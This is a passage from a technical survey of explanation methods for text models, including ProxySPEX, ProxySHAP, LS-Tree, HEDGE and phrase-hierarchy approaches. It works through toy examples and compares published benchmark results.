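The other comparison was with LASSO, a linear model fitted with a penalty on the size of its weights, which sets many of them to zero. On average across the four datasets, ProxySPEX's $R^2$ was 15% to 25% higher, depending on the number of masks. The gap widened with more masks because LASSO soon stopped improving, since a linear function cannot represent interactions however much data it is fitted to. Butler and colleagues also removed the tokens that each method considered most influential, and removing ProxySPEX's choices changed the model's output over 20% more than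 removing LASSO's. With the same masks, SPEX beat LASSO on this test only for film reviews.

### Are interactions really hierarchical?

To test their assumption, Butler and colleagues took 20 inputs each from the film reviews and the image captions. They ran SPEX on each input until its $R^2$ passed 0.9, then listed the token groups with the $k$ largest coefficients. SPEX does not assume a hierarchy, so it was a fair way to look for one. They removed each token in turn from every group on the list and calculated how often the smaller group was also on the list, a measure called the direct subset rate.

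Suppose the five largest coefficients belong to the empty group, "never", "fails", the pair "never" and "fails", and the pair "acting" and "impress". The empty group scores 1 by convention. Each single word scores 1 because removing it leaves the empty group, which is on the list. The pair "never" and "fails" scores 1 because both words are also on the list separately, while the pair "acting" and "impress" scores 0 because neither word is. The average is 0.8.

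The actual rate was above 80% for both tasks at every list length tested. As the example shows, though, the constant and the single words score fully almost automatically, so a list with few interactions would score well whatever those interactions were. A second measure is more convincing. It tests whether each group can be built by adding one token at a time, with every intermediate group also on the list, and nearly every group passed. The strictest measure, which requires all of a group's subsets to be on the list, fell somewhat as the list got longer but still supported a hierarchy.

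The evidence comes from a small sentiment classifier and an image-caption model, not from a model that writes text. ProxySPEX's good results with Llama suggest that the assumption is also useful for Llama, but they don't show how often it holds.

### Correcting the errors of the trees

Coefficients extracted from trees describe the trees, and they are wrong about the model wherever the trees are. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, found a way to correct this for single-feature scores such as Shapley values. Their method, RegressionMSR, relies on the fact that the scores of a sum are the sum of the scores:

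$$\phi(f) = \phi(\hat f) + \phi(f - \hat f)$$

Here $\hat f$ is the sum of trees and $\phi$ is the score. The algorithm calculates the first term exactly from the trees. It estimates the second term from the trees' errors on the sampled masks, using every mask for every feature's score.

Suppose the trees for the phrase "not bad" split only on "not", predicting −1 without it and 0.4 with it. Their Shapley values are 1.4 for "not" and 0 for "bad". The errors are 1 with neither word, −0.6 with only "not", −1 with only "bad" and 0.6 with both. The Shapley values of these errors are 0 for "not" and −0.4 for "bad". Adding the two sets gives 1.4 and −0.4, the correct values for the model.

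This example uses all four masks. With only a sample of the masks, the second term is an estimate, usually a good one if the trees' errors are small. Once the sample includes every mask, the result is exact even if the trees fit poorly. On eight datasets, Witter and colleagues got errors up to 6.5 times lower than those of Kernel SHAP, the standard method based on linear regression. With few queries, however, Kernel SHAP did better.

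Fumagalli and colleagues later compared such methods on eight datasets, including a text task with DistilBERT, inputs of 14 tokens and 1,440 queries per input. On the text task, the mean squared error in the Shapley values was 0.00036 for trees without the correction and 0.000031 with it, nearly 12 times lower. An improved version of Kernel SHAP had an error of 0.000077, so the uncorrected trees did worse than a method based on linear regression. Their method, OddSHAP, uses ProxySPEX to choose promising groups and then fits only those of odd size. It had the best average rank over the eight datasets but came second on the text task, with an error of 0.000046. OddSHAP is useful for estimating Shapley values, but by design it ignores pairs such as "not" and "bad".

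### ProxySHAP: the same correction for interactions

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends the correction to interactions in a method called ProxySHAP. The method scores the interaction within a group of tokens by averaging differences like the four-term one for "not bad" over the other tokens that might be present. The weights in this average come from game theory, as they do for Shapley values.

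ProxySHAP skips the Fourier coefficients and calculates these scores directly from the leaves. A mask reaches leaf $j$ if it keeps every token in a set $R_j$ and removes every token in a set $L_j$. If the leaf predicts $c_j$, the score of a group $T$ in one tree is

$$\phi_T(\hat f) = \sum_{j:\; T \subseteq L_j \cup R_j} c_j\,\lambda_j \qquad\qquad \lambda_j = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-u} (-1)^{i+u}\binom{\ell-u}{i}\,\frac{1}{i+u+r-t+1}$$

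where $\ell$ and $r$ are the sizes of $L_j$ and $R_j$, $t$ is the size of the group, and $u$ is the number of its tokens in $L_j$. Only leaves whose path tests every token in the group contribute. The fraction at the end is the weight for Shapley interactions, and other weights give other kinds of score.

For the pair "not" and "bad", $\lambda_j$ is 1 for the leaves with both words or neither, and −1 for the leaves with just one. The sum is 1 + 0.2 + 2 + 0 = 3.2, the same interaction as before. For "not" alone, the weights are ½ for the leaves that contain it and −½ for those that don't, which gives the Shapley value of 1.4.

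This formula avoids the main computational burden of extracting Fourier coefficients. A tree with $d$ levels can have $2^d$ leaves, and the $d$ tokens on the path to each leaf form $2^d$ groups, so there can be up to $4^d$ coefficients. With ten levels, that is more than a million per tree. The new algorithm doesn't have to list all those groups because the weight $\lambda_j$ depends only on four counts. A path of ten tokens contains 45 pairs, so an analyst who wants only pairs needs at most 46,080 additions for the whole tree. In Thies and colleagues' tests, the new algorithm was usually from two to more than 10,000 times as fast as Fourier extraction, though Fourier extraction was sometimes slightly faster for groups of three in trees with three levels.

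The formula reduces computing time but not the number of queries. If each query takes a tenth of a second, most of the running time is spent waiting for the model, and ProxySHAP's speed advantage over ProxySPEX shrinks. The formula also improves accuracy, because ProxySHAP doesn't have to prune coefficients to keep the calculation manageable.

### Why the correction stops helping

The correction works less well for interactions than for single tokens. A random sample of masks contains little information about any particular group of three tokens, so the estimated correction may contain more noise than the error it is meant to remove. Thies and colleagues proved that, for groups of $k \geq 2$ tokens, the variance of the estimate can grow in proportion to

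$$\frac{n^{k-1}}{\text{number of masks}}$$

They recommend using the correction only when there are many more masks than $n^{k-1}$. For a 300-word review, $n^{k-1}$ is 300 for pairs and 90,000 for groups of three. On 32 tabular datasets, correcting pairs helped with up to 90 features if there were enough masks. Correcting groups of three made the results worse above 30 features, even with many masks. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the correction mainly below 30 features. Since 30 tokens is roughly one long sentence, an analyst explaining a whole review would usually have to rely on the trees alone.

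Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets. Overall, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and than KernelSHAP-IQ, an extension of Kernel SHAP to interactions, although KernelSHAP-IQ did better on some datasets with about 30 features and many queries. The benchmark says little about language:

| Type of data | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Tables of measurements | 46 |
| Images | 5 |
| Molecules represented as graphs | 2 |
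| Text | 1 |

The text dataset again consists of film reviews, with DistilBERT as the model and 14 tokens per input. There are only 16,384 ways to mask 14 tokens, so an analyst could query the model on all of them, as Thies and colleagues did to get exact answers for comparison. The benchmark may also favour trees, because the model being explained was itself a boosted-tree model in 24 of the 54 cases. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other types of model.

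In a separate test with CLIP on 200 images with captions of about 10 to 30 tokens, ProxySHAP also beat ProxySPEX, but the correction took extra time without improving the explanations. None of the models explained in these experiments generates text, so ProxySHAP's advantage on long prompts is still a guess.

### When no single word has an effect

The hierarchy assumption fails completely for an exclusive-or, where the output depends on whether exactly one of two words is present. Double negatives are close to this. Suppose a model scores "Her acting never fails to impress" at +1 when a mask keeps both "never" and "fails" or neither of them, and at −1 when it keeps only one. The pair then has a coefficient of 1, and every other coefficient is 0. As noted earlier, no first split helps, so the greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing "never" and "fails" over the other words.

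Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, proved that for functions like the exclusive-or, the number of examples that greedy tree-growing needs rises exponentially with the number of features. An exhaustive search for the best tree would need a number that rises only with the logarithm of the number of features, but it would take far too much computation. The proof assumes yes/no features with every combination equally likely. Tan and colleagues consider this unrealistic for ordinary data, but it is exactly how ProxySPEX draws its masks.

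A tree may still split on "never" by chance, which makes "fails" useful in both branches below. In a 300-word review, five random splits in a row have less than a 3% chance of including one of the two words early enough to leave a split for the other. Boosting has many chances because it grows hundreds of trees, but it also makes many pointless splits on other words. In a simulation, Butler and colleagues built a function from ten random groups of five features, with no effects from any smaller groups. Boosted trees did poorly on this function, even though it had only ten coefficients.

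Greedy growing succeeds under a weaker condition than a full hierarchy. Tan and colleagues show that, apart from unlucky coincidences in the coefficients, the groups only need an order in which each adds at most one new feature. A function with coefficients for "never", "fails" and the trio "never", "fails" and "impress" meets this condition, although no pair has a coefficient. The "not bad" example also meets it, because both words have effects of their own.

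Real double negatives probably meet this condition too, since "fails" is a negative word even without "never". But a weak effect may not be enough in practice. The algorithm needs a number of examples at least proportional to $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the single-word coefficient it starts from. An effect ten times weaker can therefore require a hundred times as many queries.

An analyst can catch some of these failures by checking $R^2$ on new masks. If the exclusive-or causes most of the variation in the scores, $R^2$ will be close to zero. If it causes only 5%, $R^2$ can still reach 0.95, and the check will miss the failure. Shapley values will miss it too, because both words get zero. Leave-one-out can reveal it, since deleting either word from the full sentence changes the score from +1 to −1. Comparing the trees' predictions for these deletions with the model's actual scores takes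 one query per word. SPEX could find the pair directly, because it doesn't need single-word effects, but it would need many more queries.

### Can anyone use 200 coefficients?

Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients were enough to match the $R^2$ of the full list for film reviews and image captions. For a review of 256 to 512 words, that is less than one coefficient per word. But each coefficient is harder to interpret than a score for a single word. The coefficient of a three-word group adds to the model's score or subtracts from it depending on whether an odd or even number of the words is present, and people don't normally think about sentences this way.

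Even a simple question, such as how deleting "not" from "not bad" changes the score, requires arithmetic. The reader has to reverse the sign of every term that involves "not". The contributions of 0.7 and 0.8 become −0.7 and −0.8, so the score falls by 3. In a real list, a word might appear in a dozen groups. A computer can do this arithmetic instantly, and Butler and colleagues used the coefficients to calculate which words to remove for the largest change in output. The list is therefore useful as input to another program, or for answering questions about particular edits.

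For a human reader, it helps to convert the coefficients into effects that apply only when all the words in a group are present:

$$f = -0.2\,[\text{not}] - 2\,[\text{bad}] + 3.2\,[\text{not and bad}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the mask keeps the words and 0 otherwise. This version shows directly that "bad" lowers the score and that adding "not" more than offsets this. But the conversion multiplies coefficients by 4 for a pair and by 32 for a group of five, so small errors in the trees can become large false interactions.

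Larger units also make the list easier to read. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, Kang and colleagues found that the strongest three-sentence interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. A reader can check that result by reading three sentences. Two hundred groups of words scattered through a film review are harder to check, and Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to understand than single-word scores. Their experiments measured how well the coefficients predict the model's output but did not test whether people can use them. To present the result, an analyst could show only the five or ten largest interactions and report the $R^2$ they achieve on their own.

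## Hierarchies of words and phrases

ProxySPEX can return any group of words, so its lists are long and the groups overlap. A phrase hierarchy allows only groups that nest inside one another, so a sentence of *n* words has at most *n* − 1 groups of two or more words, few enough for a reader to take in at once. The hierarchy can come from grammar, or a method can infer it from the model's responses.

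### Fitting word scores to a parse tree

A constituency parse divides a sentence into phrases, then divides those into smaller phrases until only words are left. In "a waste of good performance", for example, "good performance" is a phrase inside "of good performance". Chen and Jordan (2019), in *LS-Tree*, use the parse to choose which masks to try:

1. Parse the sentence with a standard parser.
2. For each node of the tree, query the model on that node's words alone, with padding in place of the others. The node's value $v(S)$ is the log probability of the chosen class minus its log probability for the empty text.
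3. Find one number per word, $\psi_i$, so that the numbers in each node add up as closely as possible to the node's value:

$$\min_{\psi} \sum_{S \in \text{tree}} \Bigl[v(S) - \sum_{i \in S}\psi_i\Bigr]^2$$

If every phrase splits in two, the tree for an *n*-word sentence has 2*n* − 1 nodes. A 20-word sentence therefore takes 39 queries, one per node, plus one for the empty text, while ProxySPEX would use at least 170.

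The tree for "not bad" has three nodes, with values of −0.2 for "not", −2 for "bad" and 1 for the whole phrase, which is the model's score for it. No pair of word scores can match all three nodes. The best fit gives 0.87 to "not" and −0.93 to "bad", which add up to about −0.07 rather than 1.

To measure the interaction at a node, Chen and Jordan refit the scores without that node and measure how much they change. Without the node for "not bad", the fitted scores are the words' own values, −0.2 and −2. Putting the node back raises each score by 1.07, so the signed interaction score is 2.13, two-thirds of the 3.2 that the four-term difference gives. Larger phrases also include the effects of the phrases inside them, so the method first drops every node that contains the one it is measuring. To measure "very good" in "not very good", it leaves the full phrase out of both fits. In a linear model,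 every multi-word node has an interaction score of zero.

### Banzhaf values and a missing constant

Chen and Jordan justify the word scores by connecting them to Banzhaf values, which the lawyer John Banzhaf devised to measure voting power. A word's Banzhaf value is the average change in score when the word joins, over every mask of the other words:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}}\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

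Shapley values average the same changes as Banzhaf values but give equal total weight to each mask size. With three words, the Shapley weights are 1/3 for the empty mask, 1/3 for the mask with both other words, and 1/6 for each mask with one other word, while all four Banzhaf weights are 1/4. The methods agree when there are only two words, so both give "not" 1.4 and "bad" −0.4.

Chen and Jordan's theorem states that the LS-Tree fit is the only scoring rule that meets two conditions. The rule must give Banzhaf values whenever every mask is available, and its scores must not change when a mask is added whose value is exactly the sum of its words' scores. The phrase "not bad" is a counterexample because the fit violates the first condition. The phrase's tree contains every mask except the empty one, and adding that one would not change the fit because its value and predicted value are both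 zero. With every mask available, the fit therefore still gives 0.87 and −0.93, which are not the Banzhaf values.

The error comes from the proof's use of a 1992 result by Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman. The proof presents their result as showing that Banzhaf values are the coefficients of the best linear fit, and writes that fit without a constant. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) explains that their result is about the best approximation by a polynomial up to a given degree, which includes a constant. Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions*, likewise describe the Banzhaf values as leading coefficients of such an approximation. Covert and colleagues give the constant as the average score over all masks minus half the sum of the Banzhaf values. For "not bad", that is −0.3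 − 0.5 = −0.8, the same constant as in LIME's equal-weight fit.

This counterexample disappears if the fit includes a constant and counts the empty text as a node. Adding only the constant is not enough, because with three nodes and three unknowns the fit would be exact and give the leave-one-out scores, 3 and 1.2. Despite the mistake, LS-Tree can still be used as a least-squares summary of the nodes, but its scores do not inherit the properties that make Banzhaf values attractive.

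### What the parse trees showed

Chen and Jordan applied the method to a linear bag-of-words model, which adds up one weight per word, and to three neural networks. The table shows the average correlation between the networks' LS-Tree scores and the linear model's weights.

| Dataset | Convolutional network | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST: sentences from film reviews | 0.591 | 0.580 | 0.465 |
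| IMDB: full film reviews | 0.442 | 0.552 | 0.321 |
| Yelp: reviews of businesses | 0.683 | 0.684 | 0.476 |

They conclude that BERT is the least linear of the models, but its low correlation with the linear model has another possible cause. BERT learned from far more text, so it might give individual words different weights even if it only added them up. The interaction scores are better evidence. For "Funny but perilously slight", BERT's correlation with the linear model was 0.938, yet its largest interaction was at the node that joins "funny" to "but perilously slight".

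Chen and Jordan also looked at words that signal a contrast. On SST, BERT's interaction score at the node directly above "but" was 2.1 times the average for all nodes, and above "not" it was 1.7 times the average. The word "not" on its own scored 4.4 times the average, which they attribute to its uneven distribution between positive and negative reviews. Comparing single-word scores with interaction scores understates the interactions, because a word's score is the model's full response to it, while only part of a joint effect changes the fit. In three Yelp reviews containing "while", the node above the word scored 2.2 times BERT's average where it meant "whereas", and less than a tenth of the average where it referred to time.

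The interaction scores can also help detect overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training texts. When a network had overfitted, the scores varied more on new texts than on the training texts. Chen and Jordan propose stopping training when a statistical test detects this difference. The test doesn't need labels for the new texts.

### Using grammar to rule out masks

The Owen value, an extension of the Shapley value, also uses groups that the analyst supplies. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes it as an outer game in which whole groups join "all or nothing" and an inner game in which the members of one group join one at a time. With $m$ groups, and word $i$ in a group $G$ of $s$ words, the value is

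$$\omega_i = \sum_{R}\sum_{T \subseteq G \setminus \{i\}} \frac{r!\,(m-r-1)!}{m!}\;\frac{t!\,(s-t-1)!}{s!}\,\bigl[f(Q_R \cup T \cup \{i\}) - f(Q_R \cup T)\bigr]$$

Here $R$ runs over the sets of other groups, $Q_R$ contains all the words in those groups, and $r$ and $t$ are the sizes of $R$ and $T$. If every word is its own group, or all the words form one group, this is the Shapley value.

For the text "not bad, very slow", with the groups "not bad" and "very slow", the Owen value uses 12 of the 16 masks. It never queries the model on "not slow", because that mask would split both groups. The savings grow when groups contain smaller groups. *ShapBPT* (2026), which applies the idea to images, sets out the calculation for a whole tree, using only masks that keep the groups on other branches intact. A balanced tree of 16 words then needs at most 256 of the 65,536 masks.

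*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) explains a language model's choice of the next word using a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it modifies. The method scores a word by adding it to sets of other words and averaging the change in the next word's probability. Each set consists of every word at higher levels of the tree and any selection of the other words at the same level.

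In the tree for "not bad", "bad" is at the top and "not" is below it. This example uses the toy scores in place of probabilities. "Bad" can join only the empty set, so it gets −2. "Not" can join the empty set or "bad", so it gets the average of −0.2 and 3, which is 1.4. The two scores add up to −0.6, whereas Shapley values add up to the model's score of 1. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that their scores need not add up to the prediction.

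In one of their tests, they kept the highest-scored half of each sentence and measured the total fall in the probabilities of the ten likeliest next words. A smaller fall is better. These are the results for a dataset of short factual statements:

| Method | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.711 | 0.572 |
| LIME | 0.689 | 0.590 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.760 | 0.257 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.786 | 0.283 |
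| SHAP's tree-based method | 0.708 | 0.546 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.638 | 0.350 |

SyntaxShap did best on Mistral but worse than leave-one-out on GPT-2. On Mistral, however, leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values did worse than random scores, which is hard to explain if the test measures faithfulness. The GPT-2 results look more reliable, and the two methods that ignored grammar did best on that model.

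Amara and colleagues also examined 22 sentences in which Mistral's prediction ignored a negation, as in "A father is not a father". SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in more than 80% of them. They infer that faithful explanations can conflict with human expectations. The same ranking could also occur if the explanation were wrong, or if the negation changed the predicted word's probability without changing which word was most likely. The method also depends on the parser, so they recommend it only for fairly simple English sentences.

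### Building the tree from the bottom up

Other methods infer the hierarchy from the model. Contextual decomposition, which James Murdoch, Peter Liu and Bin Yu developed for LSTMs, scores a phrase by tracking its contribution through the network. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended the method to other networks and used the scores to build a tree.

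At each layer, the method splits every number into a part $\beta$ from the phrase and a part $\gamma$ from the rest of the text. A layer that multiplies by weights treats the parts separately and divides its constant, or bias, between them in proportion to their sizes. Many networks also use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The rule for it is

$$\beta' = \text{ReLU}(\beta) \qquad\qquad \gamma' = \text{ReLU}(\beta + \gamma) - \text{ReLU}(\beta)$$

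If $\beta$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is −3, the function returns 0, but the method assigns 2 to the phrase and −2 to the rest of the text. The phrase's score is its $\beta$ at the last layer. Calculating this score requires the network's weights and intermediate values.

The algorithm builds the tree up from single words. It takes the highest-ranked words, tries adding the next word on either side, and ranks each longer phrase by how much the added word changed the score. It repeats this until it has used the whole sentence. Singh and colleagues illustrate the result with "not very good", in which "very good" is strongly positive and adding "not" makes the phrase negative.

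The trees can help locate mistakes. An LSTM wrongly classified one film review as positive. The review's tree correctly showed "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The score became positive only when the two phrases joined, so the fault lay in how the LSTM combined them.

Singh and colleagues asked eleven graduate students to use the explanations to pick the more accurate of two models. One was a copy of the other with a quarter of its weights scrambled, which lowered its accuracy on film reviews from 85.8% to 79.8%. On film reviews, the students did significantly better with the trees than with integrated gradients or with scores from deleting words. The difference between the trees and plain contextual decomposition was not significant, so the experiment does not show that the hierarchy itself helped. The students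 also said the trees made them trust the model more, but an unfaithful explanation could also increase trust.

The tree-building algorithm needs only a way to score a group, so a black-box analyst could score each group by the effect of deleting it. Singh and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. They altered the images slightly to fool the classifier and compared the order in which pixels joined the tree before and after. The correlation was 0.59 to 0.76 with contextual decomposition but only 0.13 to 0.26 with deletion. These results are for images, but they suggest that trees built by deletion, without access to the model's internals, may be less stable.

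### Separating a phrase from its context

A joint effect is the difference between a phrase's score and its parts' scores. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* that the parts' scores must therefore exclude the effect of surrounding words. Leave-one-out fails this requirement because deleting "bad" from "not bad" also removes its joint effect with "not".

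Contextual decomposition also fails this requirement, because the share of the bias it assigns to a phrase depends on the other words. Suppose the bias is 2, the phrase contributes 3 and the other words contribute −1. The phrase gets three-quarters of the bias, for a total of 4.5. If the other words contribute −3 instead, the phrase gets half the bias, for a total of 4.

Jin and colleagues' remedy is to average over contexts. Their *sampling and occlusion* method uses a language model to replace the words around a phrase $p$, then measures the effect of padding out the phrase in each version:

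$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[f(x^{(k)}) - f(x^{(k)} \text{ without } p)\bigr]$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th version of the sentence. Suppose the word before "bad" is "not", "very", "so" and "really" in four versions, and that "bad" changes the score by 1.2, −3, −2.6 and −2.4. The average is −1.7, so "bad" counts as negative even though it is part of a compliment here. The method needs only queries to the classifier, but the language model needs suitable training texts. The score describes a phrase's usual effect, and Jin and colleagues accept that this makes it partly a global explanation.

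The experiments in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* replaced up to ten neighbouring words and drew 20 versions per phrase. The method's scores were compared with people's sentiment ratings for every phrase in the SST parse trees, which tests whether the scores are plausible but not whether they are faithful to the model. For BERT, the scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the ratings, compared with 0.49 for feeding the phrase to BERT on its own, 0.41 for deleting the phrase from the original sentence, and 0.37 for Singh and colleagues' method.

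For single words, Jin and colleagues judged the quality of explanations by their correlation with a linear model's weights. Their method scored 0.63 for BERT on SST, which they count as a success. Chen and Jordan found a correlation of 0.465 for the same type of model and dataset, but took the low figure as a sign of how far BERT departs from linearity. The correlation depends on both the quality of the explanation and the model's departure from linearity, so it can measure one only if the other is established independently.

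Jin and colleagues' method scores phrases but does not choose them. For film reviews, they used the parse trees that came with the dataset. For the task of identifying how people and organizations in a sentence are related, they built the trees with Singh and colleagues' algorithm.

### Splitting from the top down

HEDGE, the method in Chen and colleagues' 2020 paper on hierarchical explanations, starts with the whole text and repeatedly cuts one span of words in two. At each step it compares every possible cut in all the current spans and makes the one where the two sides interact least. It doesn't need a parser or access to the model's internals.

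The first cut in "a waste of good performance" illustrates the rule. Each side of the cut is the only context for the other, so the interaction is a four-term difference like the one for "not bad". The probabilities of "negative" in the table are invented, with 0.95 for the full text and 0.50 for the empty text.

| Cut | Left side alone | Right side alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / waste of good performance | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
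| a waste / of good performance | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| a waste of / good performance | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| a waste of good / performance | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

The algorithm separates "a" first. If the scores without "a" are similar, "performance" goes next, which leaves "waste of good" as a group.

After the first cut, other spans may affect the interaction, so the rule averages the four-term difference over every combination of those spans being present or absent. By the last cut in a 20-word sentence, there are 18 other words and 262,144 combinations. HEDGE therefore considers only the spans immediately on either side of the one being cut and replaces everything else with padding. When there is a neighbour on each side, the weights are 1/3 for neither neighbour, 1/6 for either one alone and 1/3 for both. Each possible cut then takes 16 queries, because there are four combinations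 with four terms each. Chen and colleagues justify this shortcut by assuming that words interact mostly with their neighbours.

Once a span exists, HEDGE scores it by giving it to the model alone:

$$\psi(\text{span}) = f_{\hat y}(\text{span}) - \max_{y' \neq \hat y} f_{y'}(\text{span})$$

Each phrase's score is the probability of the predicted class minus that of the most probable other class. If "waste of good" alone is negative with probability 0.97, it scores 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94. If "good" alone is negative with probability 0.08, it scores 0.08 − 0.92 = −0.84. The reader can then see the point at which "waste" outweighs "good".

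The published rule splits text where the interaction is lowest, and a negative interaction counts as lower than zero. This causes trouble when words together lower the probability of the predicted class. Suppose a review classified as negative contains "not bad", and the probability of "negative" is 0.55 with only "not", 0.88 with only "bad", 0.27 with both and 0.50 with neither. The interaction is −0.66, so the rule would separate "not" from "bad" before separating words that do not interact at all. Using the absolute value of the interaction would avoid this.

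Chen and colleagues also tried merging words from the bottom up with the same interaction score. In "a waste of good performance", this method merged "waste" and "good" only at the last step. They explain that the bottom of the tree has more spans, which makes the interaction estimates less accurate, and that the errors accumulate with each merge.

### How HEDGE performed

In the deletion test for BERT on SST, with 20% of the words removed, HEDGE scored 0.479, compared with 0.464 for leave-one-out, 0.462 for sampled Shapley values and 0.134 for LIME. HEDGE also scored highest for the LSTM and the convolutional network, and on longer reviews, though leave-one-out beat it when the test removed only a few words. Sampled Shapley values, the closest rival in many of these comparisons, took 200 times as much computation as HEDGE.

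The test evaluates HEDGE's practice of feeding each word to the model by itself, but not HEDGE's trees. Jin and colleagues tested almost the same practice on BERT and found a correlation of 0.20 with a linear model's weights, one of the lowest in their results. HEDGE narrowly beat Singh and colleagues' bottom-up method on the cohesion score.

Individual trees are more informative. BERT correctly classified one film review as positive, and its tree kept "not a bad" together. An LSTM classified the same review as negative, and its tree did not keep the phrase together and marked "bad" as strongly negative. Chen and colleagues found the same difference between the two models for "never fails".

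In a human evaluation of HEDGE, nine people guessed the LSTM's predictions for 100 film reviews from the top-scoring word or phrase of up to five words. Their guesses matched the prediction 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME, 82% with leave-one-out and 68% with Singh and colleagues' method. The participants also saw the review itself, and the LSTM was right about 87% of the time, so someone who ignored the explanation and judged every review correctly would have done about as well as people did with HEDGE. The low scores for some methods suggest that a bad explanation can mislead people, but the experiment gives little evidence that a good one helps.

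### Phrases with gaps

HEDGE and the method of Singh and colleagues group only neighbouring words. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, object that transformers such as BERT compare all positions in a text at once, so distant words can also interact. Some tasks require the model to combine distant words. For example, when a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the decisive words may be "has a" in one and "available" in the other.

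Their method merges whichever two groups interact most, wherever they are. It takes an existing scoring method and measures how much removing each group changes the other's score:

$$\phi_{ij} = \bigl|A(g_i) - A_{-g_j}(g_i)\bigr| + \bigl|A(g_j) - A_{-g_i}(g_j)\bigr|$$

Here $A(g_i)$ is the score of group $g_i$, and $A_{-g_j}(g_i)$ is its score after removing $g_j$. With leave-one-out, "not" scores 3 when "bad" is present and −0.2 when it is absent, a difference of 3.2. The difference for "bad" is also 3.2, so the total is 6.4, twice the size of the interaction. The absolute values avoid HEDGE's problem with negative interactions.

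Ju and colleagues tested the method on BERT with SST and with MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like the one above. The table shows the average fall in probability after deleting 20% of the words.

| Method | SST | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.420 | 0.682 |
| LIME | 0.558 | 0.789 |
| Singh and colleagues' trees | 0.390 | 0.611 |
| HEDGE | 0.441 | 0.709 |
| Ju and colleagues, with leave-one-out | 0.563 | 0.768 |
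| Ju and colleagues, with LIME | 0.619 | 0.873 |

Ju and colleagues' scores for HEDGE and leave-one-out on SST are close to those in the HEDGE paper, but their score for LIME is four times as high as the paper's 0.134 and well above HEDGE's. They fitted LIME to 2,000 masks per text. LIME's low score in the HEDGE paper most likely resulted from poor settings, especially since LIME also did well at finding planted words in BERT. The paper's results are therefore weak evidence that HEDGE outperforms LIME on BERT.

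Allowing gaps also helped, as a version that merged only neighbouring groups did worse on both datasets than the one that could merge any two. But on SST, even merging groups at random slightly beat plain leave-one-out. Ju and colleagues suggest that in a short sentence, random groups often contain meaningful combinations. The test itself may also favour random merging. The leave-one-out version scores a group by deleting all its words together, and the test then deletes the top groups, so having more groups to choose from is an advantage even if the groups are meaningless.

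Allowing gaps within groups makes the explanation harder to read. The groups can no longer be drawn as a tree above the sentence, so Ju and colleagues show only the newly merged group at each level. Gaps also increase the number of possible trees, which gives an algorithm more opportunities to fit noise. A five-word sentence has 14 possible binary trees if groups must be continuous and 105 if they need not be.

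Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, aim to find non-contiguous groups of words more quickly. Their Poincaré method places BERT's embeddings in a hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of nodes in a tree grows with depth. One trained projection arranges texts by label, and another makes the distances between words match those in a dependency parse. The method combines these distances with an estimate of each word's contribution, then repeatedly merges the closest pair of groups. It is not a black-box method, because it needs the model's embeddings.

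The Poincaré method took 2.2 seconds on average to build one tree for a Yelp review, compared with 16.2 and 20.4 seconds for Ju and colleagues' two versions and 70.3 seconds for HEDGE. On film-review sentences, deleting 20% of the words lowered the probability by 0.352 with the Poincaré method, 0.195 with Ju and colleagues' LIME version and 0.134 with HEDGE.

The accuracy figures are less convincing than the times. Chen, Li and colleagues call their estimate of a word's contribution a Shapley score, but the formula is leave-one-out. For "not bad", it would give 3 and 1.2 instead of the Shapley values of 1.4 and −0.4. Removing this score hurt their results more than removing either projection, so much of the gain may come from leave-one-out's similarity to the deletion test. The competing methods also did unusually badly. For example, Ju and colleagues' leave-one-out version scored 0.117 here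 and 0.563 in its own paper, on similar sentences and with the same type of model.

### Hierarchies for large language models

A prompt can contain thousands of words, too many to test every split or pair, so methods for large language models tend to take their hierarchy from the layout of the text. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) applies a multi-level Owen value to the structure of long documents and estimates it by sampling orders in which parts of the text are added. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) starts with coarse units and moves to finer ones, using only the model's responses to altered inputs.

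Working in levels reduces the number of deletions. Leave-one-out on a document of 50 sentences with 20 words each takes 1,000 deletions. Deleting each sentence first, and then each word in the three most important sentences, takes 110. But a sentence can look unimportant because another one repeats its content, and then the search skips its words.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* does not score individual words. For its comparisons, it adapts LIME to whole sentences, on the grounds that removing single tokens from a prompt damages the syntax and adds noise. The explanations therefore cannot identify a single word, such as "not", that changed the answer.

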